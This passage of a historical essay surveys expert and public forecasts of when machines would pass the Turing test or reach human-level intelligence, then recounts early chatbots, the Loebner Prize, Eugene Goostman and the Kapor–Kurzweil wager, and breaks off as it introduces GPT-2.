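People usually quote the overall median of 2040, but it was heavily influenced by the AGI conferences, which supplied 42% of the replies. The other three groups gave dates around 2050. Most surprisingly, the philosophers' median was two years earlier than that of the most-cited researchers, even though Dreyfus had been a main speaker at the philosophers' conference and Müller and Bostrom describe the group as often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. AI Impacts lists 2040 for the most-cited researchers, but Müller and Bostrom's table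 has 2050.

Seven respondents answered "never" for the 50% date and 28 did for the 90% date, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the medians. Leaving out the seven makes little difference. Including the 28 would move the median fourteen places later in the list of answers, so the published 90% date of 2075 is somewhat too early.

Müller and Bostrom thought that a machine meeting their definition would very likely be able to pass a classic Turing test. If their respondents agreed, most expected a machine to be able to pass by 2040 or 2050 at the latest.

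### Machine-learning researchers in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017) ran the first large survey of the people driving progress in AI. They invited 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. They defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

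They also combined the answers differently. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's points, averaged the curves, and found that the average reached 50% in 2061, 45 years ahead. A few people with very late dates can lower the average curve, so this isn't quite a median forecast.

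The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Some respondents were asked instead about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. HLMI requires machines to do every task, which would include every occupation, so full automation can't come later than HLMI. Yet the combined forecast for full automation was 122 years, 77 years later than for HLMI, so at least one of the forecasts doesn't reflect a settled belief. Perhaps people picture a robot surgeon when they read "occupation" and something vaguer when they read "task".

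A subtler change to the question also affected the forecasts. Some respondents saw probabilities and estimated the years, while others saw years (10, 25 and 50 years ahead) and estimated the probabilities. In Grace and colleagues' analysis, people who estimated years expected HLMI about 30% sooner.

Forecasts also varied with where respondents had taken their first degree. The combined forecast was 30 years for those who took it in Asia and 74 for those who took it in North America. Seniority and citations made no clear difference, which eases the concern that the results were skewed because the people who replied had fewer citations and fewer years in the field than those who didn't.

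Grace and colleagues asked about 32 milestones narrower than the Turing test, several of them involving language, but not about the test itself. Between 24 and 52 people answered the question about each milestone.

| Milestone | Respondents | Years to a 50% chance | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 46 | 7.2 | 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 42 | 8.0 | 2024 |
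| Handle telephone banking as well as human operators | 31 | 8.2 | 2024 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 42 | 9.6 | 2026 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 47 | 10.0 | 2026 |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 27 | 33.0 | 2049 |

The telephone banking task comes closest to the Turing test. The machine would have to handle one-off requests from real customers, such as for a replacement card, without annoying them more than a human would. But customers have no reason to test whether the operator is human. A machine could do the job perfectly even if it told them it was a machine.

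Together, though, these answers suggest that in 2016 researchers expected machines to handle ordinary written and spoken language within about ten years, some 35 years before they expected HLMI. Someone with those expectations could easily have predicted that a machine would pass the short test in the 2020s or early 2030s. The best-seller date suggests that they thought long, original writing was much harder, and they might have said the same of a test lasting hours.

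A 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh found similar dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) among other kinds of expert. Grace and colleagues report that its median dates were 2061 for AI researchers and 2065 for roboticists.

### The summer before GPT-2

Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran the last of these surveys in July and August 2018, about six months before OpenAI announced GPT-2. They approached people at random at ICML, at the general AI conference IJCAI and at a conference on human-level AI in Prague. Of the 406 who gave an email address, 164 completed the survey.

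The questions were about shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of these tasks, and gave a 50% chance that separate systems could together do half of them in 10 years, 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. For a single, broadly capable system, the medians were 32.5 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%. The 50-year forecast for a single system is the closest to HLMI and gives a date of 2068. AI Impacts lists 2074, which comes from combining the respondents' probability curves.

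Asking about different shares of tasks shows how much the predicted date depends on the last few per cent. For separate systems, the expected wait doubled when the threshold rose from 90% of tasks to 99%.

After adjusting for job, region and gender, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at the Prague conference expected a single system that could do 99% of tasks to arrive in roughly half the time that the other respondents did. The survey also included some predictions about the next few years, such as whether an OpenAI program would beat professionals at the video game Dota 2. Of the 157 experts, 41 gave at least one of these a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, which is rarely sensible for an uncertain event.

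### Where the majority stood

| Asked in | Survey | Turing test or HLMI? | Median or combined 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | Gordon and Helmer | Neither: IQ test in English | Graph only | – |
| 1972 | Michie | HLMI, loosely defined | 2022 | 50 |
| 2005 | Bainbridge | HLMI: equivalent of a brain | 2085 | 80 |
| 2006 | AI@50 | Stricter than HLMI: every aspect of intelligence | After 2056 | More than 50 |
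| 2009 | Goertzel and colleagues | Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | HLMI: most professions | 2040 | about 27 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | HLMI: every task | 2061 | 45 |
| 2017 | Walsh | HLMI | 2061 and 2065 | 44 and 48 |
| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | HLMI: 99% of paid tasks | 2068 | 50 |

The later dates in the last column probably reflect changes in the surveys, rather than growing pessimism among experts between 2012 and 2018. The organisers went from surveying AGI enthusiasts to surveying machine-learning researchers, and from asking about "most professions" to asking about "every task". Grace and colleagues warned that earlier surveys with easier definitions should produce earlier dates. Growing pessimism would also be odd given that about two-thirds of the researchers in the 2016 survey said progress had been faster in the second half of their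 careers than in the first. Testing whether experts have changed their minds requires putting the same question to the same kind of people twice, preferably to the same individuals, as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) did on a small scale after GPT-2.

The choice of respondents can move a date by decades, even when everyone answers the same question. In 2012–13, attendees of the AGI conferences and the most-cited authors gave dates ten years apart, and in 2016, Asian and North American researchers gave dates 44 years apart. Wording made an even larger difference, since asking about "every occupation" instead of "every task" moved the date by 77 years. A change of five or ten years between two surveys could therefore easily come from different respondents or a reworded question alone.

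Despite all this, the majority view on HLMI is fairly clear. In 1972 most of the experts polled thought it was at least fifty years away. From 2012 to 2018 most gave it an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2070, with AGI researchers at the early end of that range and machine-learning researchers towards the late end.

No survey recorded a majority view among AI researchers on when a machine would pass the Turing test. The 21 people surveyed at the AGI conference leaned towards 2040, and they were probably more optimistic than their colleagues about a hard test. Answers from the wider field about translation, essays and telephone banking suggest that researchers expected machines to handle everyday language around the mid-2020s, so years before GPT-2, many may already have expected a machine to pass the short test fairly soon.

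## What the general public expected

Before large language models, pollsters do not seem to have asked a representative sample of the public when a machine would pass the Turing test. In 2010 they did ask Americans whether a machine would do something very similar by 2050, and four in five said yes. Most of the other evidence concerns HLMI, which lay people tended to expect earlier than most experts.

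### Talking computers by 2050

In April 2010 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and *Smithsonian* magazine telephoned 1,546 adults in the United States and asked them about life in 2050. Interviewers asked 779 of them whether by then there would be computers that could "carry on a conversation just like a human being". Pew Research Center's *Life in 2050* (2010) reports that 28% said this would definitely happen, 53% said it probably would, 13% said it probably wouldn't and 5% said it definitely wouldn't. The margin of error was 4.5 percentage points.

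If "probably" means a better than even chance, about 81% of Americans thought there was at least a 50% chance of talking computers by 2050. We can't tell how soon they expected them, because someone who expected them in 2015 would have given the same answer as someone who expected them in 2049.

Respondents did not agree with every prediction. Of the 28 developments Pew asked about, only two got more agreement: the election of a woman as president (89%) and most Americans having to work into their seventies (86%). A cure for cancer got 71%. A majority (55%) rejected the idea that scientists would be able to read people's thoughts from brain scans.

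Pew described the result as a forecast that computers would pass the Turing test. The question interviewers asked was looser, with no mention of a judge or of deception. A respondent could have imagined chatting with a machine that everyone knew was a machine. The 81% is therefore better evidence about the short test than about the long adversarial test.

The result doesn't contradict the sceptical vote at the AI@50 conference four years earlier, which was about every aspect of human intelligence.

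The public was less confident about art than about conversation. In Pew Research Center's *US Views of Technology and the Future* (2014), 51% of Americans expected computers to make art indistinguishable from human work within fifty years. That is thirty points lower than the figure for conversation, even though the deadline was fourteen years later. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 similarly expected machines to write a best-selling novel decades after handling everyday language tasks.

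### What pollsters asked instead

Most of the older polls were about how computers would affect people. Robert Lee surveyed Americans in 1963 and published the results in 1970. He found that people saw computers both as beneficial tools and as "awesome thinking machines". So the idea of a thinking machine was familiar long before most people had used a computer, but Lee measured attitudes to the machines of 1963 rather than expectations about when a machine would think.

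Around 1971 a polling company interviewed 1,030 Canadians for their government. According to Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1971), 70% agreed that computers would cause unemployment, 62% that computers made individuals seem like numbers, and 55% that computers would make people think less. In 1987 the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether artificial intelligence would do more harm or more good; 39% expected more harm and 20% more good. Monmouth University repeated the question in 2015. We can infer little from these polls about dates, because someone who expects harm may think it is fifty years away or already happening.

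CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) came closer to asking what machines could ever do. Of 1,021 American adults interviewed by telephone that February, eight in ten said computers could never be considered truly alive, and 53% said computers would never be able to tell right from wrong. A machine doesn't have to be alive or have a conscience to pass the Turing test, so the people who gave these seemingly sceptical answers might well have agreed with the majority in Pew's poll.

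### Lay forecasts of HLMI

In August 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein asked people online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" He got 888 answers. According to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*, about half gave dates before 2050, and the median fell somewhere between 2030 and 2050.

Klein's poll sampled neither the general public nor AI researchers, though it is often listed beside surveys of experts. AI Impacts says only that the answers came from unspecified "friends", so it is unclear whom they represent. Müller and Bostrom note that Klein was working with the AI company Novamente and the Singularity Institute at the time, so the friends probably included many people who already found the subject exciting.

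Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked experts and lay people the same question, using Müller and Bostrom's "most professions" definition of HLMI. The lay respondents were 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. They had followed a link in an article about a program that had just beaten top poker players. The experts were 200 authors from AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. Walsh surveyed all three groups between 20 January and 5 February 2017.

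| Chance of HLMI | Readers | AI experts | Robotics experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2026 | 2035 | 2033 |
| 50% | 2039 | 2061 | 2065 |
| 90% | 2060 | 2109 | 2118 |

The last three options respondents could choose were 2100, "after 2100" and "never", so the two dates in the 2100s are rough. The 50% dates are more reliable, and the readers' was 22 years earlier than the AI experts'.

The readers' answers were also consistent with each other, so they seem unlikely to have been random. Before asking about HLMI, Walsh asked everyone which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades. The median reader picked 37, the median AI expert 33 and the median robotics expert 29, and people who picked more occupations tended to expect HLMI sooner.

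The website's readers weren't typical of the public, though, since 85% had a degree and 40% reported an income of at least $100,000. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of GovAI, an AI governance research group, surveyed a broader sample of 2,000 Americans. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that the median respondent gave a 54% chance of HLMI by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

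Zhang and Dafoe also combined the answers into an average curve, as Grace and colleagues had done for the 2016 survey of researchers. That curve reached 50% in 2026, 35 years before the researchers' date of 2061.

### Why lay people gave earlier dates

One possible explanation is that the public and the experts were forecasting different things. Grace and colleagues' definition required machines to beat people at every task, which is much harder than beating the median person at almost every task.

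Zhang and Dafoe doubted that a difference in definitions explained their result, partly because they thought the gap was too large. But a change of wording had moved the researchers' forecast by 77 years in 2016, so it could easily produce a gap of 35 years.

Their other reason was a July 2017 pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They wrote that the pilot used Grace and colleagues' definition and still got early dates, with a median chance of 44% by 2027 and 62% by 2037. But the definition they quote from the pilot describes computers that "operate with the intelligence of an average human being". That is a far easier standard than Grace and colleagues', so the pilot doesn't settle the matter.

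Walsh's survey is a better test, because everyone in it read the same definition and there was still a gap of more than twenty years. Lay people may have read that definition more loosely, though. Some evidence for this comes from the AIMS survey of American adults, which Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues ran once in 2021 and twice in 2023 (*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2024). *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* gives median forecasts of two years for artificial general intelligence and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Researchers often use the first two terms for much the same thing, and superintelligence means something far beyond both. Respondents who put human-level AI and superintelligence in the same year probably weren't distinguishing between them very carefully.

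The influence of news and films is harder to assess. Walsh's respondents had just read a story about a machine beating people, which could have made further victories seem close. But Zhang and Dafoe didn't recruit people through a news story, and their respondents gave even earlier dates. Some people may also have believed that a machine had already passed the Turing test, since many newspapers reported in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had done so.

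Only one in five people in the CBS poll had seen none of the films about AI on its list, which included *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*. CBS did not ask when people expected HLMI, so we can't compare the forecasts of people who had seen the films with those of people who hadn't. The idea of a thinking machine is also much older than most of those films. Penn State describes early office cartoons about an "electronic brain" that had taken over a worker's thinking. Stories like these could make HLMI easy to imagine, but it is less obvious why they would make people expect it by 2026.

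Voice assistants can't explain the Pew result, because Pew did its interviews about eighteen months before Apple put Siri on its phones. They could have influenced the later surveys, since a majority of Americans owned a device with voice recognition by 2015, according to Monmouth University. But using these devices could have raised people's expectations, or lowered them when the devices failed to understand simple requests.

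Guessing at convenient numbers probably did affect the GovAI result. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents picked from a set of answers, each of which GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* converts to a number, so the quartiles in the published table are mostly 30%, 50%, 70% or 88%. The famous 54% isn't one of these values, but it equals the average answer for 2028, as it would if the analysts had filled in missing answers with the average. Either way, 54% means little more than "about as likely as not".

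People who have no idea often choose the middle answer. If they choose it for 2028, the curve-fitting method gives them a 50% date of 2028, so their uncertainty looks like optimism. A pollster interviewed by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, said that up to about a fifth of Americans choose "not sure" on some questions about AI when offered it. The median in the GovAI survey did rise with each later date, so people weren't choosing the middle every time. But respondents only have to realise that more time makes an invention more likely to give rising answers.

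Question format alone doesn't explain the gap. Zhang and Dafoe gave people the years and asked for probabilities. Among the researchers surveyed in 2016, that format produced later dates than asking for years directly.

Experts may also have given later dates because they knew more about the obstacles. Walsh listed common sense, handling physical objects and understanding language as areas where AI still struggled, and he thought the public's expectations needed managing, but he didn't test whether knowing about these obstacles explained the gap. The GovAI survey suggests that a general technical education makes only a modest difference. The 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering gave a median chance of 50% by 2028, against 54% for everyone else, and both groups gave 70% by 2038. The difference was larger for 2068, with medians of 73% for the graduates and 88% for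 everyone else.

Not all specialists gave late dates. Walsh noted that his readers' 2039 was very close to the 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where the largest group of respondents came from AGI conferences. So the gap is between the public and mainstream AI and robotics researchers. The 22 years in Walsh's survey are a fairer measure of it than the 35 years in GovAI's comparison, because Walsh kept the definition the same. Some of those 22 years may reflect knowledge of the obstacles and some may come from a looser reading of the definition, but none of these surveys can separate the two.

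### Did the public think it was far off?

In 2010 most Americans expected computers to converse like people by 2050, and in 2018 the median respondent thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about as likely as not within ten years. These polls don't support the claim that most Americans thought human-like machines were far off before the recent language models.

The Pew result gives only a deadline, forty years away, so it is compatible with the public believing that machines that could pass were far off. Many people may also never have thought about the question until a pollster raised it, and may have answered "likely" without planning for it. But this would show that the public paid little attention to the subject, which is different from believing that it was far off. Outside the United States, the evidence is too thin for a conclusion either way, since Walsh's readers were mostly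 Australian and American and had chosen to take part.

Later polls suggest that the public's forecasts changed surprisingly little once people could talk to capable chatbots. In 2018, the combined GovAI forecast for human-level AI was 2026, eight years away. In 2023, the AIMS median was five years, or about 2028. The two surveys used different questions, so the two-year difference means very little.

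Two polls by the company Public First allow a closer comparison because they cover the same forecast in successive years. In the later poll, 55% of Americans believed that AI would reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% the year before. The median respondent's date was therefore in the 2030s, not far from the 2039 that Walsh's readers gave in 2017.

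## Contests and a wager that put expectations to the test

From the 1960s until just before GPT-2, people could also watch machines attempt the Turing test. Most were simple programs that fooled some people for a few minutes but failed against a determined questioner. Observers drew different conclusions from this about when a machine would really pass.

### ELIZA and PARRY

Joseph Weizenbaum's paper *ELIZA*, published in January 1966, described a program he had written at MIT that held typed conversations. He explained in detail how it worked so that readers would be less impressed by it. ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords, picked the one with the highest rank and rearranged the sentence using a rule attached to that word. One rule, for sentences with "you" followed later by "me", kept the words in between and added a stock phrase, so "It seems that you hate me" became "What makes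 you think I hate you". The rule would have worked equally well with a nonsense word in place of "hate". If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed a remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had mentioned earlier. The largest dictionary anyone had tried had about 50 keywords.

Even so, Weizenbaum reported that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He didn't say how many, and he hadn't run a controlled trial. He attributed this to ELIZA's best-known script, which imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' statements into questions. If you tell a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and the reply is "Tell me about boats", you assume the psychiatrist knows what boats are and has a reason for asking. Users likewise assumed that ELIZA understood them, though it didn't.

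According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, not as a chatbot, and it became famous largely by accident. He was disturbed when his secretary asked to be left alone with the program and some psychiatrists thought it could grow into automated therapy. In the 1970s he wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (Smithsonian Magazine, *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*).

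In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby tested a program called PARRY, which imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients did no better than chance at telling them apart. Paranoid patients often ignore questions or change the subject, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber called this trick "PARRY's finesse" and quoted Weizenbaum's parody of it, a "model" of an autistic patient that never replied and could therefore run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

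Neither program passed the test Turing had described, because ELIZA's users weren't trying to detect a machine and Colby's psychiatrists couldn't ask their own questions. But both showed that a very simple program could fool people if it played a character they expected to give odd replies.

### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, paid for an annual contest that began at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Its organisers said they were confident that a system would pass the Turing test within 10 to 20 years (between 2001 and 2011). They knew that no program of the time could pass an open test, so they made theirs easier by letting each entrant choose a single topic. The judges had to stick to that topic and talk naturally, without "trickery or guile".

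The organisers recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement. They had planned for four human participants, but some of the rented computers failed, leaving two humans and six programs. Shieber, who was a referee, says the judges had about seven minutes with each, though The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* gives fourteen. Each judge ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for humans.

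Joseph Weintraub's program won, and five of the ten judges took it for a person. Across all six programs, however, judges made that mistake only 8 times out of 60, or 13%. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them thought no human could know so much about the subject.

The rules also helped the programs. The organisers had told the judges that at least two participants were human. Only two humans were left, so a judge who mistook one of them for a machine had to call at least one machine human to follow the instructions. Epstein, the psychologist who ran the contest, accepted that this could have forced a mistake in two cases.

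Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation" as his topic, though it is really a style. A judge could take his program's nonsensical replies as whimsy. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then asking the same question several times, but the rules against trickery banned both.

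Other entrants also found ways to avoid difficult questions. Thomas Whalen, who had won in 1994, gave his 1995 program the character of a barely literate cleaner who read no newspapers and missed prime-time television because he worked nights. Another entrant's program typed so slowly that a judge had time for only one or two questions. In 1995 the organisers removed the topic restriction and allowed trick questions, and most of the judges were computer journalists. The programs did considerably worse that year than before.

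Jason Hutchens (1997), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, describes studying the transcripts of past contests and finding that the biggest giveaway was a program repeating itself word for word. He then gave himself one month, February 1996, to write a program that could beat entries their authors had worked on for years, and he won. He had argued that if he succeeded, there was something wrong with the contest.

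Loebner promised a grand prize of $100,000 and a solid gold medal for a real pass, though he later required the winning program to handle sound and pictures as well as text. A text-only pass would earn $25,000. Nobody won either prize, and each year's best program received a bronze medal and usually a few thousand dollars. Education Week (1994) reported that Loebner still expected an eventual winner. Minsky called the contest an "obnoxious and unproductive" publicity campaign and offered $100 to anyone who could get Loebner to stop it. Loebner replied that the contest would end when someone won the grand prize, so Minsky would owe the winner $100 and was now a co-sponsor.

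Shieber objected that the contest couldn't measure progress. He imagined a prize for human-powered flight founded in 1492, with a winner every year. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first contest, and everyone else starts building bigger springs. Twenty-five years later the head of the committee announces that human-powered flight has made little progress. Epstein had similarly said after the 1991 contest that conversation programs had improved little on ELIZA. Shieber thought this was a mistake, because almost all the entrants were amateurs, while researchers were working on smaller problems whose solutions would not show up in an annual contest.

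I think Shieber was right about this. The winners' poor performance was good evidence that hobbyists couldn't pass the test with keyword tricks, but weak evidence about when researchers might pass it by another method. But he also thought a real attempt was out of the question for a long time, and that success would come at an unpredictable date.

Some observers did take the contest as evidence about the whole field. The New Atlantis essay uses the 1991 transcripts to argue that trying to make computers think is absurd. Nobody seems to have polled people before and after a contest, so we can't tell how common that reaction was. The last contest in the traditional format was in September 2018, five months before OpenAI announced GPT-2. The chatbot Mitsuku won for the fourth time, and nothing in the results suggested that machines were about to get much better at conversation.

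### Eugene Goostman

On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, thirty judges tested five programs at the Royal Society in London. One program played Eugene Goostman, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and ten of the judges took it for a human. The organisers announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. They counted a program as passing if judges mistook it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations, according to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014).

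Kevin Warwick, the professor who announced the result, defended the test's design. Each judge talked to a human and a machine at the same time, as in Turing's game, and could raise any subject. An outside academic adjudicated. These were improvements on the Loebner contest of 1991.

The pass mark was much harder to defend. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London both pointed out at the time that the mark was only Turing's forecast. In *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), Shieber added that the judges had been right almost 70% of the time, but would have had to guess if the machine had been indistinguishable from a person.

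The result was also very close to the organisers' threshold. If one more judge had guessed correctly, the program would have fooled nine out of thirty, exactly 30%, and there would have been no announcement. A program that fooled one judge in four on average would fool ten or more out of thirty about 20% of the time. The sample was also too small to support the critics much, since judges who were only guessing would get at least twenty out of thirty right about 5% of the time.

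Even by the 30% standard, Goostman was not the first program to succeed. The conditions of these trials varied a lot:

| Year | Program | Taken for human by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Weintraub's program | 5 of 10 judges (50%) | One topic, no trick questions |
| 2008 | Elbot | 3 of 12 judges (25%) | Five minutes, shared with a human |
| 2011 | Cleverbot | 59% of 1,334 votes | Audience voted as well as judges |
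| 2012 | Eugene Goostman | 29% of judges | Five minutes |
| 2014 | Eugene Goostman | 10 of 30 judges (33%) | Five minutes, shared with a human |

These scores show no trend. The highest came from an audience vote, and the 1991 program scored better than Goostman did 23 years later because its judges had to be polite.

Five minutes also left time for few questions. A judge told Shieber that the system was slow and that, with two conversations to manage, he might average only four or five exchanges in each. With so few exchanges, the persona had a good chance of working. Vladimir Veselov, one of the program's creators, said the boy could claim to know anything, but at his age it was reasonable that he didn't know everything. His imperfect English excused other mistakes. Kurzweil (2014), in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, argued that using a child speaking a second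 language effectively restricted the conversation, even if the judges could ask whatever they liked.

I don't think the persona was cheating, since Turing had allowed the machine any trick, but it stopped working when someone asked the right questions. Kurzweil asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he put in two and then two more, which a real 13-year-old could answer even with poor English. The program replied "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the exact number. It also kept asking where he lived after he had told it. Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has and got "Something between 2 and 4".

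Other critics wanted a much harder test. Shanahan said that Turing would have required far longer conversations before crediting a machine with human-level intelligence, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. Cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* demands a machine that could be somebody's pen pal for life. WNYC's *The Turing Test Is Not What You Think It Is* (2014) calls the denunciations a bit odd and compares the result to a weaker football team winning on penalties. That comparison seems fair if the program is judged against Turing's 1950 forecast, but the organisers had announced that it had passed the Turing test itself.

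The announcement doesn't seem to have made specialists expect a real pass any sooner. The Conversation's *Is passing a Turing Test a true measure of artificial intelligence?* (2014), a commentary published that month, called every date before 2029 "just silly". Kurzweil kept his date of 2029 and said that experts had been moving towards it. He remembered the consensus at the 2006 AI@50 conference as 25 to 50 years, but most people who voted there on simulating every aspect of human intelligence chose a longer wait or "never". He also believed his forecast was now the median view, although the one expert survey that had asked about the Turing test gave a median of 2040.

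Kurzweil had a particular reason to care whether Goostman had passed. People were congratulating him on winning a $20,000 bet.

### The Kapor–Kurzweil wager

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. It was the first wager on Long Bets, a project Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly founded to make people more accountable for their predictions. Wired's *Wanna Bet?*, which introduced the project, called most pronouncements about the future "cheap talk".

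The stakes are limited evidence of what the two men believed. Long Bets allows only even odds, so Kurzweil could have taken the bet whether he thought his chance of winning was 55% or 95%. Gwern also points out in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that the stakes earn the bettors no return while they wait. Both men had reputations to protect, and the publicity may well have mattered more to them than the money. The bet's more useful result was a written definition of passing the test, which took them months to negotiate.

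The rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) require three human judges, one computer and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours, for a total of 24 hours per trial. The candidates may invent their life stories. A committee of three runs the test. Each bettor has one representative on it, and those two choose the third member. Machines can attempt the test before 2029, and the rules provide for a final session that year.

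The computer has to meet two conditions. First, at least two of the three judges must decide it is human. Second, each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed those of at least two of the three humans.

Here is an invented scorecard. Suppose that Judges A and B decide the computer is human and Judge C decides it is a machine, and that they rank the candidates as follows:

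| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Bill | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cara | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The computer meets the first condition because it fooled two judges, and the second because its median rank of 2 equals Bill's and beats Cara's. It therefore passes, even though Judge C identified it as the computer and ranked it last.

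Now suppose that Judge B still thinks the computer is human but swaps its rank with Cara's, so that the computer gets a 1 and Cara a 2. The computer's median falls to 1 and Cara's rises to 2. The computer has still fooled the same two judges, but it fails because its median is now below those of all three humans. The second condition therefore rules out a machine that judges accept as human only with some hesitation.

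A perfect impersonator could also fail the ranking condition. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet the condition in about 56% of trials. The rules call for at least three trials in a session but don't say how to combine them, so the committee would have to decide. If the computer had to meet the condition in all three trials, a perfect impersonator would succeed about 18% of the time. If it had to meet the condition in only one of the three, it would succeed about 92% of the time.

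Kapor and Kurzweil both ruled out Goostman without needing these calculations. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) records that when the Long Now Foundation, which administers the wager, asked on Twitter whether the 2014 test was rigorous enough to settle it, Kapor replied "Not at all". Kurzweil agreed, although accepting the result would have won him the bet.

### Can a machine learn about life from text?

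Kapor explained his side of the bet in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002). He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because he thought these mostly required recalling facts. In the Turing test, however, a judge could ask about anything in human experience. People's bodies, physical surroundings and emotions shape what they think. Kapor expected a smart judge to expose a computer, which has none of these, by asking about such experiences.

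Kapor thought a machine would fail to learn about human experience by reading, because people learn mainly by living. They can't fully put into words much of what they know about touch, movement and feeling, so it isn't in books. Scanning a library might produce a kind of "idiot savant", he wrote, but a judge would easily tell it from an ordinary person.

Kapor also doubted that anyone could build a mind by copying the brain, as Kurzweil proposed. Nobody knew whether information processing was all that mattered. Scientists had previously compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, and Kapor expected the computer comparison to be abandoned too.

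Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, answered that machines would have bodies too, real or virtual. He agreed that emotion was central and said that understanding it would be a main aim of brain research. He set aside whether a machine could be conscious, because the test measures only performance. A machine would have to model itself and others well enough to talk about them, and he saw no reason why it couldn't.

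Kurzweil thought Kapor's strongest point was the one about book learning. He answered that machines would also learn by dealing with people directly and by observing huge numbers of human interactions online. He admitted that a machine would still have to invent a human past and defend it under questioning, which is hard even for people. He concluded that a machine would need to be more intelligent than a human to pass, and he bet that one would be.

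Kurzweil was right to separate consciousness from performance, and that distinction weakens Kapor's argument. A machine doesn't need to know how a burn feels to pass the test if it can write about burns as people do, and people have written a great deal about burns, grief and bad knees. Kapor needed to show that a judge would notice the absence of whatever people leave out of their writing in a typed conversation, but he mostly assumed it. Still, his argument led to a testable prediction that a machine trained only on text would not fool a smart judge who asked about ordinary life.

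## GPT-2 and the case that it was a turning point

### What OpenAI announced

Kapor had bet that a machine couldn't learn enough about human life from text to fool a smart judge. Seventeen years later, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), a blog post of 14 February, introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI had trained it only on text, 40 gigabytes from about 8 million web pages, more than ten times as much as it had used for its previous model, GPT. To avoid junk, the researchers took only pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and a few other users had voted for.

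GPT-2's only training task was to predict the next word. As Radford, Wu and colleagues explained in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the technical paper behind the announcement, this is enough to give a probability to any text at all:

p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

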